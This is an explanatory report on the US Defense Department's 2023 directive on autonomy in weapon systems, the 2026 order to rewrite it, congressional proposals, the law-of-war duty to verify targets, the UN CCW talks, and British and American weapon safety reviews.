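The central rule of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by wire or laser, or unarmed vehicles.

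Testers must try each weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must also finish an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. A munition without a working radio link can only end the engagement.

The controls must show operators which actions they need to take and which the system will take by itself. According to Hawley, a Patriot crew lacked that knowledge in 2003, when its director ordered launchers to be made ready and one fired.

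The directive also requires engineers to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures", including human error, jamming and coding mistakes. But it defines "minimize" as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission, since a weapon that never fires would have the lowest risk. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, although it assigns a Pentagon under secretary to oversee work on minimum thresholds. Two missiles could therefore both comply even if one matched the wrong ship to its target ten times as often as the other.

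### No rule that a person must be in the loop

Many people believe the directive requires a person to approve every target, and Pentagon officials have encouraged this belief. NOTUS's June 2026 news report *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

The text contains no such requirement, and it explains how officials can approve autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service says US policy does not prohibit them. It interprets human judgement as broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and a commander can make all of those decisions before launch. The official may have meant only that a person always decides to use the weapon, which would be accurate, but most readers would take "in the loop" to mean that a person approves each strike.

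The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, explains that the right level of judgement differs between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. This flexibility is useful in practice because requiring a person to approve every shot would rule out Phalanx's automatic mode in the few seconds when only a machine is fast enough.

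Because the rule is flexible, it is hard to show that a weapon breaks it. The rule also concerns design, so a weapon complies if it allows people to exercise judgement, even if they then exercise it badly. On the night USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets, its captain had to decide on each shot, so in that respect the ship's system would have met the standard.

### The senior review

Some autonomous weapons need senior review twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before fielding, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

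Formal development starts only after a preliminary design review, so engineers can experiment with early prototypes without approval. Fielding means any operational use, even of a prototype, so a service cannot avoid the second review by labelling a weapon it uses in combat experimental.

The first review mostly covers the design and the plans. Officials check that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that the planned tests are strict enough for the harm a mistaken engagement could do, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

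In the second review, officials look at how the weapon performed in realistic tests, whether its operators have adequate training, and whether engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings or data that could cause failures. Much of this would belong in a safety case, but the directive does not require anyone to write a single structured argument or publish the results.

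Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles or staffed bases against objects, when attacks are urgent or come in overwhelming numbers
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, which could include jamming a drone's radio

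Exempt weapons still need ordinary testing and a legal review. The directive also says that programmes should document why a weapon is exempt.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. A programme with a waiver does not need the approvals. It must still follow the general rules on human judgement and testing, but it skips the review in which top officials would have checked that it had.

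### Four systems under the directive

The table applies the 2023 text to four kinds of system described earlier, as if American forces had proposed each as a new weapon.

| System | Example | Most likely class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile assigned a particular ship | LRASM | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Munition seeking any matching radar | Harpy | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| Automatic defence of a crewed ship | Phalanx in automatic mode | Operator-supervised | No |
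| Classifier that only informs a pilot | Project Overwatch | Part of a semi-autonomous weapon | No |

The missile is exempt if a person selected its target and the crew's procedures "maximize the probability" that its seeker detects no other target. The directive sets no minimum for that probability, so a crew that uses the best available procedure may comply even if dozens of other ships remain in the search area.

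The glossary makes the classification less certain. It defines target selection as the "identification" of a target for engagement, but it also allows a semi-autonomous weapon to identify potential targets on its own. The most sensible reading is that the operator decides which ship to attack and the missile only finds it, though this reading holds up less well if two ships match the description.

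The directive requires officials to see test results before they let a reviewed weapon enter service, but it sets no such deadline for exempt weapons. The Navy's decision to field LRASM 1.1 before its dedicated operational test therefore does not clearly break the directive, although other acquisition rules may apply.

The radar-seeking munition is the clearest of the four cases. Its target is "any radar that matches this library", which is a type of target and so does not count as a "specific target group". Neither of the exemptions for defence applies, because the munition is unsupervised and is used to attack.

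The exemption from review is for weapons without any mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. Users therefore could not avoid the review by sending this weapon only against one air-defence unit that they had already located, even though it might count as semi-autonomous on that mission. Commanders also need specific approval before they use an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions.

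Drones like the Altius are harder to classify because they could choose targets by themselves, but their owners intend to use them only with an operator's approval. The directive's flow chart exempts a weapon from review if it is "only intended" for semi-autonomous use, but one of the directive's paragraphs requires review of weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. A program manager could argue that an autonomous mode nobody plans to switch on does not count.

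Phalanx, the ship's defence, fits its exemption closely because the exemption was evidently written with such weapons in mind, but two of the exemption's terms are hard to apply. It covers "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, but doesn't specify whether an aircraft with a pilot inside counts as equipment. Phalanx can engage such an aircraft automatically. The weapon must also be "supervised". An operator has no time to veto Phalanx's fastest engagements, so the gun meets that condition only if supervision includes the earlier decision to leave automatic mode on.

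The pilot's classifier is the least certain case. The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, and a program that labels radar signals is not itself a weapon. But the F-35 carrying it is an armed aircraft, and the directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that use autonomy to identify potential targets and point them out to operators. On this reading, the testing rules apply to the classifier as part of the aircraft. The directive would probably not cover the same program if it ran on a computer at headquarters and sent its labels to the pilot by radio, even though the pilot would see the same symbol.

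*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 CSIS paper, proposes closing this gap by counting software that selects targets and directs weapons as an autonomous weapon in itself. Its definition covers only software that selects and engages targets without an operator, so it would exclude a classifier that only informs a pilot. Elsewhere, however, the paper proposes extending the directive to any military software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include the classifier and perhaps a program that schedules refuelling, so the Pentagon would need a narrower test.

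### Whether retraining means retesting

Engineers retrained the classifier between Overwatch flights. The directive's rule on changes applies after a system has completed its initial operational test. Overwatch was a company's demonstration of a program still in development, so the rule probably did not apply to the retraining.

Retraining the program in a fielded aircraft would require new tests, because it changes how the program sorts signals. Under the directive, "any further changes" must undergo appropriate testing to make sure that critical safety features have not got worse. The Congressional Research Service reads the directive the same way and gives machine learning as an example of a change that requires new tests.

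The directive leaves open how much testing is "appropriate". It favors automated tools such as simulation where feasible, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, decides when a change requires more. It also requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the software with new data, so it was meant to provide for both quick updates and renewed testing.

Suppose the classifier knows 50 kinds of emitter, and engineers want 95 per cent confidence that a retrained version mislabels each kind less than 1 per cent of the time. It must correctly label 299 independent examples of each kind, or 14,950 in all, without an error. Replaying ten recorded signals a second, the test would take 25 minutes. An aircraft that meets 20 suitable emitters per flight would need almost 750 flights. Frequent retraining is therefore compatible with the directive only if recorded or simulated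 signals can provide most of the evidence. Engineers can use recordings to check whether the program has forgotten an old emitter, but not to learn how it handles conditions that nobody has recorded.

Retraining a weapon that has passed senior review could also trigger a new review if its algorithms, targets, missions or surroundings change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The maker of the Swedish attack drone can send out a retrained model within a day. An American version could probably learn from new pictures of the same vehicles without a new review, but adding a new type of vehicle would change its set of targets and could trigger one. Officials cannot complete two rounds of approval every day, so they would be tempted to approve a very broad set of targets at the start, which would make the review less useful.

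### What is known about actual reviews

No public source names a weapon that has been through senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found "no weapon system is known to have gone through" the review. When asked at a January 2023 briefing whether any weapon had been reviewed under the 2012 directive, a Pentagon official said he could not comment on individual systems. As of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not confirmed whether the United States had such weapons or was developing them.

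There may have been few reviews or none, because the exemptions cover most of the autonomous functions that US forces are known to use. There may also have been secret reviews, which the 2019 finding can't rule out because it covers only what was publicly known. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no official statement that it had not.

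Congress may know more, because a 2024 law requires the Pentagon to report to it every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

### Supporters and critics of the directive

The 2023 revision made the existing rules clearer without changing them much. Michael Horowitz said in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023) that one aim was for people inside and outside the Pentagon to understand the text the same way. Horowitz ran the Pentagon office responsible and also co-wrote the nine-country study of automation bias. An analysis in Lawfare argued that the old directive's lack of clarity had held back weapons with any degree of autonomy. Supporters therefore think a clear review makes a weapon easier to build as well as safer. Experts in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes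 ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) saw the revision as permission to go ahead.

A 2018 US government white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, also argues on humanitarian grounds that automated target identification and selection can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. This is plausible where a machine identifies targets better than a person, but it depends on error rates that the Pentagon has not published for any of the weapons described here.

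Human Rights Watch says the directive shows that the Pentagon takes the issue seriously, but considers it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal dangers. It also criticises the secrecy about reviews and wants it to be clearer who decides whether a weapon needs one. The 2023 text partly addresses the lack of clarity by creating a working group that advises on whether a review is needed. The criticism of secrecy holds, because outsiders cannot tell a strict review from one that approves everything or one that never took place.

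### The order to rewrite it

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. It also ordered an annual review of the text.

The memorandum gives few clues about what should change. The new version has to fit a general policy that calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable and controllable. The memorandum uses "controllability" to mean that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. It does not mention senior review or "appropriate levels of human judgment", so it doesn't show whether the new version will keep them.

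Other events that year added to the suspicion that the administration wanted looser rules. Arms Control Today reports that in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. In February and March, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to rights.

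In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, warned that a rushed rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He also warned that an enemy might provoke such an accident in an allied country so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire by weapons and by software that only recommends targets. The question about software matters for aircraft like the F-35 because the 2023 text is least clear on that point. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June, and had not heard back when he spoke to NOTUS the following week.

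Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons and that the 2023 text can adapt to new technology. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, thought any AI policy might be out of date within six months, which is an argument for the yearly review.

Three months after the deadline, no new text, or credible report of one, seems to have appeared in public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the update without releasing it. A 2023 law requires it to tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, but not the public. The previous version was cleared for public release, so the absence of a new one is slight evidence that the update is late.

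The Pentagon has meanwhile continued to reorganise around these weapons. An internal memo set deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). It is not publicly known which rules the command will work under.

### What Congress proposed and what is already law

On 10 June, five days after the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would have turned much of the directive into law, so the Pentagon could no longer have rewritten those parts on its own. Arms Control Today describes the draft as largely favourable to autonomous weapons, since it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

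The draft would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had promoted the second phrase. According to Arms Control Today, this responsibility would require operators to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if it failed. The weapon would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of target.

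These rules would be stricter than the directive, which lets officials approve a weapon that nobody supervises. A munition like Harpy, with no known abort command, would have trouble complying. A cruise missile whose radio link fails in flight might too, unless the law accepted a link that works most of the time.

The draft would also ban using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The register could fill one of the largest gaps in the evidence, because it would cover cases like the third friendly jet that Gettysburg targeted but did not fire at.

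By mid-October the House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. That month, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong protections in the final act.

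The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, appears to be the text that the two chambers negotiated. One section covers standards for networked, autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones. The Senate committee's approval in June is weak evidence that the committee's wider framework will become law, because negotiators often drop provisions. For example, they removed measures to integrate the US and Israeli militaries, according to *US-Israel integration measures dropped from defense bill, sources say* (Zengerle, 2026). The framework remains a proposal until the bill is enacted.

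A narrower rule is already in force. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces its text. The secretary of defense must notify the defence committees of every waiver within 30 days, describing the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it should last. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.

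The rule also applies to "any successor directive", so it would outlast a rewrite, but it covers only waivers. If a new directive exempted more weapons from senior review, or abolished the review, the committees would receive fewer waiver notices even though officials were checking less. The committees would instead learn of the change through the separate requirement to report changes to the directive.

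### The test office's budget

The directive's testing rules depend heavily on DOT&E. The office approves the operational test plans for major weapons, sets standards for collecting data on weapons in service, and decides which software changes need extra tests. Its reports also provide most of the independent public evidence about LRASM and SeaRAM.

The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, Arms Control Today reports, though Congress will set the final amount. The Senate committee's draft would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected. With a third of the money, it would have to examine fewer programmes or examine each less closely, while software retraining creates more versions to test.

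In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported on Pentagon projects with AI capabilities, including some for recognising targets. Officials said the projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Directive 3000.09 makes the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI binding on weapons, and one of those principles requires testing throughout a system's life. A smaller test office would be less likely to notice when a programme skips this testing.

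## The legal duty to verify a target and the UN talks

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, but its forces remain bound by the law of war. That law requires people who plan or decide on an attack to check that the target is military. Lawyers disagree about how anyone can do this when a weapon finds its own target. Governments have discussed rules for such weapons in Geneva for more than a decade.

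### What Article 57 requires

The duty comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and that no other rule protects it. Sari notes that the British military manual applies this to everyone from commanders-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative. The duty depends on whether the person has any discretion over how to carry out the attack.

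Article 57 requires commanders to do "everything feasible" to verify a target, so a commander who checks carefully and is still wrong has not broken the rule. The governments that negotiated the protocol rejected a stricter draft that would have required planners to "ensure" that the target was military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so a commander may consider the danger to a reconnaissance patrol or a shortage of drones.

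Countries differ on how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Norway's manual allows an attack if this is more likely than not, France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and the United States requires an honest belief based on more than speculation. In the F-35 example, only half of the emitters that a classifier with 95 per cent accuracy called hostile were hostile, so its label alone would not meet even Norway's standard.

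More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain. The United States, Israel and Iran have not, but Sari considers the duty to verify part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. The US military's law manual tells attackers to review how reliable their information is and confirm they have the intended target.

The protocol's detailed rules mainly concern attacks that could harm civilians on land. For fighting at sea or in the air, it requires "all reasonable precautions", so an LRASM crew's duty to verify comes mostly from customary law. The duty is meant to protect civilians, such as those aboard Iran Air flight 655, rather than friendly forces, such as the aircrews shot down by Patriot batteries in 2003.

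### The four parts of verification

Sari divides verification into four tasks. A drone crew looking for a mobile rocket launcher, for example, has to gather information, such as images and radio signals. It also has to judge how reliable that information is, since a picture may be old or show a decoy. Someone must decide whether a rocket launcher is legally a military objective, which it is. Finally, the crew must confirm that the vehicle it is about to strike is the launcher and not a lorry.

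In NATO's planned strikes, headquarters decides a target's legal status from a file, and whoever carries out the strike confirms the object just beforehand, which may be weeks later. According to the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting a target on an approved list does not complete the duty to verify it, because the facts may change.

The last task is the difficult one for autonomous weapons. Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked", which Sari reads as particular objects rather than types. Appeal judges took a similar view in the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb commander, when they refused to treat attacks as lawful on the basis of the kind of zone they took place in. By the same reasoning, drawing a kill box on a map does not make everything inside it a lawful target.

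### Whether people can finish the job before activation

The ICRC accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, but holds that only people may determine whether an attack is lawful. Because nobody intervenes after an autonomous weapon is activated, people must make that determination beforehand. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins when someone activates the weapon, much as several rules on mines apply from the moment soldiers lay them.

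This is why the ICRC wants commanders to assess every possible strike in advance and prefers that targets be military by nature, such as missiles and military radars. A warship normally remains a military target throughout a patrol, but a civilian lorry or bridge becomes a lawful target only in particular circumstances, such as while an army is using it. A stored description cannot reflect such changes.

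Sari objects that when a crew launches a Harpy, there is no particular radar to verify. Planners can decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, but cannot confirm that a given transmitter is such a radar until the weapon has found it. The duty therefore continues after launch, and the weapon performs part of it. If people had to do all the verification and could never finish it before activating the weapon, every autonomous weapon would be illegal. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC wants to ban only autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict.

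The ICRC's partial answer is that if planners know that everything in the area that could match the profile is a lawful target, they have in effect verified all the candidates together, so it matters less which one the weapon strikes. Planners may be able to know this about an empty stretch of sea for an hour, but hardly about a town where vehicles come and go.

Sari's reading fits the text better, since the text concerns particular objects and does not require a person to perform every step. But this reading does not let commanders leave verification to the weapon whenever it suits them. Sari argues that if a person could verify the target more reliably than the weapon, "everything feasible" normally requires that person's involvement. The exception is when the military disadvantage of the delay would far outweigh the added protection.

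### Two weapons compared

Sari applies the four tasks to two weapons, one modelled on Harpy and the other on the Spice 250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael that recognises targets with a camera and deep learning. Users normally assign each Spice 250 a particular target, but Sari imagines one that searches an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown.

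| Task | Harpy | Spice 250 used to search an area |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | People compile the signal library, and the weapon detects signals | People prepare the target profiles, and the weapon searches with its camera |
| Judge reliability | People set the required certainty, and the weapon compares each signal with the library | People set the required certainty, and the weapon classifies each object by learned features |
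| Decide legal status | People, before launch | People, before launch |
| Confirm this object | The weapon, when a signal matches | The weapon, which also ranks the candidates and tracks its choice until impact |

People make the legal decision for both weapons, but targets are harder for the bomb to recognise. Harpy recognises a radar by its transmission, which is closely tied to what makes it a target. The bomb recognises a gun by features it learned to associate with guns in training, and a lorry carrying a crane may share some of them. If the software could also adjust its own profiles, it would be changing the category that people had approved.

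Whoever sets the required certainty before launch has to know roughly how much traffic to expect. Suppose the bomb recognises 95 per cent of real guns and wrongly matches 1 per cent of lorries. In an area with one gun and 20 lorries, about 83 per cent of its matches are correct (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20)). With 200 lorries and the same settings, only 32 per cent are correct, which fails Norway's standard. This dependence on traffic supports the ICRC's demand for tight limits on area and time.

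Attackers must also refrain from an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Sari argues that nobody can weigh this until the weapon has found a specific target, and describes three ways to comply after that. The weapon can send its data to a person, make the assessment itself, or break off the attack when it detects possible harm to civilians. He considers current AI incapable of making the assessment.

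Harpy has no camera and no known link to its crew, so it appears unable to do any of the three for a radar parked beside a hospital. Sari does not apply the argument to Harpy in this way, but the argument would restrict the weapon to places where planners have already ruled out such civilian harm. That restriction would be close in practice to what the ICRC wants.

### Who is answerable for a mistake

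Suppose the searching bomb destroys a crane lorry and kills the driver. No person confirmed that target. Engineers trained the software, an intelligence officer approved the profile, and a commander chose the area and the time. If they all worked carefully, nobody has broken Article 57. A careful soldier who makes an honest mistake hasn't broken it either, but in that case there is an obvious person to question.

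*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes such a mistake. As a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos authorised his men to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to enemy fighters. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. His approval did not prevent the mistake, but it made clear who had decided. He thinks autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or at high altitude, but opposes letting them make that decision in close ground combat.

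The June 2026 draft from the UN talks states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". This rules out blaming the software but doesn't settle which person is responsible. The most obvious candidate is the commander who activates the weapon, because that decision puts the profile, the required certainty, the area and the time limit all into effect. A commander who doesn't know how often the weapon makes mistakes in similar surroundings would struggle to show that they did everything feasible to verify the target.

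People can therefore share the work without leaving a gap in responsibility, provided that the armed forces record who set each limit and what they knew. Criminal punishment is harder to impose because it usually requires intent or recklessness. Several slightly careless people could together cause a death without any of them committing a crime, although their state might still owe compensation if the attack was unlawful.

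### Why a lawful weapon can still make an unlawful attack

Article 36 of the same protocol, from which the British organisation Article 36 takes its name, requires states to determine before using a new weapon whether the law would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. It is disputed whether customary law extends this duty to states outside the treaty. The US is one of those states, but its armed forces conduct legal reviews under their own regulations. The protocol doesn't require states to publish the results, and no outside body checks them.

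Reviewers consider whether forces can use the weapon lawfully in the circumstances they normally expect. The ICRC distinguishes this question from whether a particular attack is lawful, which depends on the facts at the time. Harpy could pass its review because its users can send it to an area where the only matching signals come from enemy radars. But a commander who sends it to a radar he knows is beside a crowded hospital may still be attacking unlawfully.

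The legal review of a weapon that uses trained software depends on whether anyone can predict what the weapon will do. The ICRC argues that using a weapon whose output users cannot understand, predict or explain amounts to "blind firing", and that such a weapon is unlawful in itself. Trained software could avoid that problem if realistic trials showed how often it errs in each type of environment. But retraining could outdate those results, and lawyers might then have to review the weapon again.

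### What the June 2026 draft includes and excludes

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, negotiated elements of an "instrument". The group's instructions left open whether the instrument would be a binding treaty.

The draft of 5 June 2026, as Sari quotes it, covers combinations of weapons and other technology able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening. It excludes weapons for which the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets"; describing only the type of target is not enough. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) used the same three verbs but did not contain this exclusion, which entered the draft in March at a session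 where some delegations warned that the definition might cover ordinary homing missiles.

| System and use | Under the June draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LRASM assigned to one ship | Excluded | People determined the target |
| Harpy searching an area | Included | People chose only a type of target |
| Brimstone searching for a tank column that the crew has located | Excluded | People determined the group |
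| Brimstone sent to a road junction in case tanks pass | Included | The missile finds its own target |
| Phalanx or Patriot in automatic mode | Probably included | The system picks an object and fires unless someone stops it |
| Phalanx in manual mode | Excluded | An operator fires |
| Project Overwatch | Excluded | The software only labels emitters |
| Landmine | Probably excluded | Delegations widely regard existing CCW rules as sufficient |

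Whether the draft covers Phalanx is uncertain because states disagree about what "select" means. In 2018 Britain told the experts that such guns detect targets but do not select them by their own reasoning. The ICRC counts both close-in weapons and mines as autonomous. Covering Phalanx would not by itself ban it, since the draft prohibits only some of the weapons it covers. Users of the rest would have to obey existing law and keep an appropriate level of human judgement and control, which need not be constant.

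The exclusion closely resembles the Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon and is just as hard to apply when an LRASM might find two ships of the same class. According to a United Nations transcript of the experts' final session, Nigeria supported adding "specific" before "group of targets". The added word would make it harder to describe every tank in a district as a group.

Another proposal would have excluded a weapon from the definition only if people also determined "the moment of engagement". According to a separate United Nations transcript, one delegation objected that what matters is who chooses the target. The added condition might have brought LRASM into the definition, because its crew cannot set exactly when the missile will find and strike a moving ship.

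The definition also leaves a loophole for human approval. It covers only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target by themselves, so an operator who approves every target the software proposes, without checking any of them, could take the weapon outside it. Sari considers this a valid concern, and suggests returning to "select and engage" and defining selection broadly enough to include identification.

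The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted, according to a transcript of the United Nations' preparations for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The table's classifications therefore apply only to the June wording.

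### The November 2026 decision

The CCW's members had to decide at a review conference in November what to do with the experts' work. Their main positions were far apart:

- **Russia** said in September that existing law was sufficient, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.
- **The United States** proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).
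- **Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama** wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year.
- **Britain and China** welcomed the experts' report and called for a new mandate with broad support, without committing themselves to a treaty in their September statements.

The ICRC considered the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a binding treaty. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) also wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because they could strike wounded or surrendering soldiers. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed a compromise under which states would complete a draft treaty by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Six days after he released the proposal, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that Løvold cites as evidence of broad support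 for international controls.

The conference ended before dawn on 21 November. Members agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The Science Diplomat reports that the experts have two years to write it. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says most states had wanted a mandate for a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames the United States as well as Russia for the failure to agree on one.

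The members moved from discussing possible elements to drafting an instrument, though it is fair to call the result a collapse if the aim was a treaty mandate. Any member can still block the text, so a state that opposes binding rules can insist on a voluntary document or a narrower definition. The duty to verify targets already applies to every weapon in the table, whatever the members decide.

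## British safety cases and American hazard reviews

Besides the legal review, engineers have to show that a weapon is acceptably safe. In Britain, a contractor normally writes a safety case, and a named official judges the remaining risk. In the United States, engineers list and rate the hazards, a safety board reviews their work, and the rating determines how senior the official who accepts the risk must be. The rules of both systems are public, but the public evidence on the weapons described so far includes none of the completed documents.

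### Three meanings of "safe"

People who call a weapon safe may be answering any of three questions.

| Question | An example of failure | Where Britain deals with it | Where the United States deals with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe for its own crew? | A missile explodes in the ship's magazine | Safety case and munitions review | Hazard analysis and weapon safety board |
| Does it hit what it should? | SeaRAM misses an incoming missile | Trials, and the safety case if a miss endangers life | Operational tests |
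| Does it spare what it should not hit? | Phalanx hits USS Missouri | Safety case and legal review | Hazard analysis, legal review and, for some weapons, senior review |

A weapon's good performance on one measure is poor evidence of its performance on another. In 2003, for example, Patriot did well against Iraqi missiles in the same weeks that it shot down two friendly aircraft.

Separate offices often handle the three questions. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, several of whom worked in the Pentagon's AI office, write in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) that Pentagon reviews of performance, safety, cybersecurity and ethics traditionally "operate in isolation". In their example, a safety board confirms that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable but does not realise that misleading sensor data could make the robot move dangerously. They propose a single structured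 argument that would cover all these subjects and reuse existing documents. The proposal does not bind any weapons programme.

### What Britain requires

British employers owe a duty of care to their staff and the public, and the UK Ministry of Defence accepts that its own duty includes managing the risk to life from military systems. When the ministry writes Defence Standard 00-056 into a contract, the contractor must produce a safety case, keep a log of hazards and update both as the design changes. It must also supply different kinds of evidence, so that one faulty test cannot undermine the whole argument. The same requirements apply to equipment bought from abroad. A standards catalogue lists Issue 8, dated 14 October 2023, as the current edition of the standard.

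The standard covers risk to life, so it clearly applies to firing at a friendly aircraft. It applies to missing a target only if the miss endangers people, as it would for a gun that protects a ship's crew.

The contractor argues that the weapon is safe, but only an "accountable person" named by the ministry can decide whether the risk is acceptable. That person has to find it both tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". Under the second condition, the ministry must make any further improvement unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a cheap software change would stop a launcher from firing while its IFF receiver was faulty, the ministry would have to make the change even if the risk were already tolerable. The ministry must reduce an intolerable risk whatever the cost.

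Two of the standard's requirements matter especially for autonomous weapons. Contractors must consider harm from functions that work normally, as well as from faults. They must also investigate unexpected behaviour, because an autonomous system may surprise its users even when it works as designed, so a surprise may or may not be a sign that it is unsafe.

If the contract provides for them, the contractor also writes "command summaries", which set out the safety case's assumptions and limits for commanders. A captain might read, for example, that the case for automatic mode assumes a working IFF receiver, but this would help only if the captain were also told when the receiver failed.

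Munitions have additional rules, which began as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 520. The Defence Safety Authority, the ministry's safety regulator, later reissued them. Under these rules, a panel outside the project reviews the safety evidence. JSP 936 covers dependable AI. Its first part, published in November 2024, directs project teams to apply the ministry's AI ethics principles and makes named senior officers responsible for this. It adds to the safety rules, and projects still need a safety case.

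### The Nimrod Review

A safety case can meet every formal requirement and still miss a fatal hazard. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had recently completed the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence.

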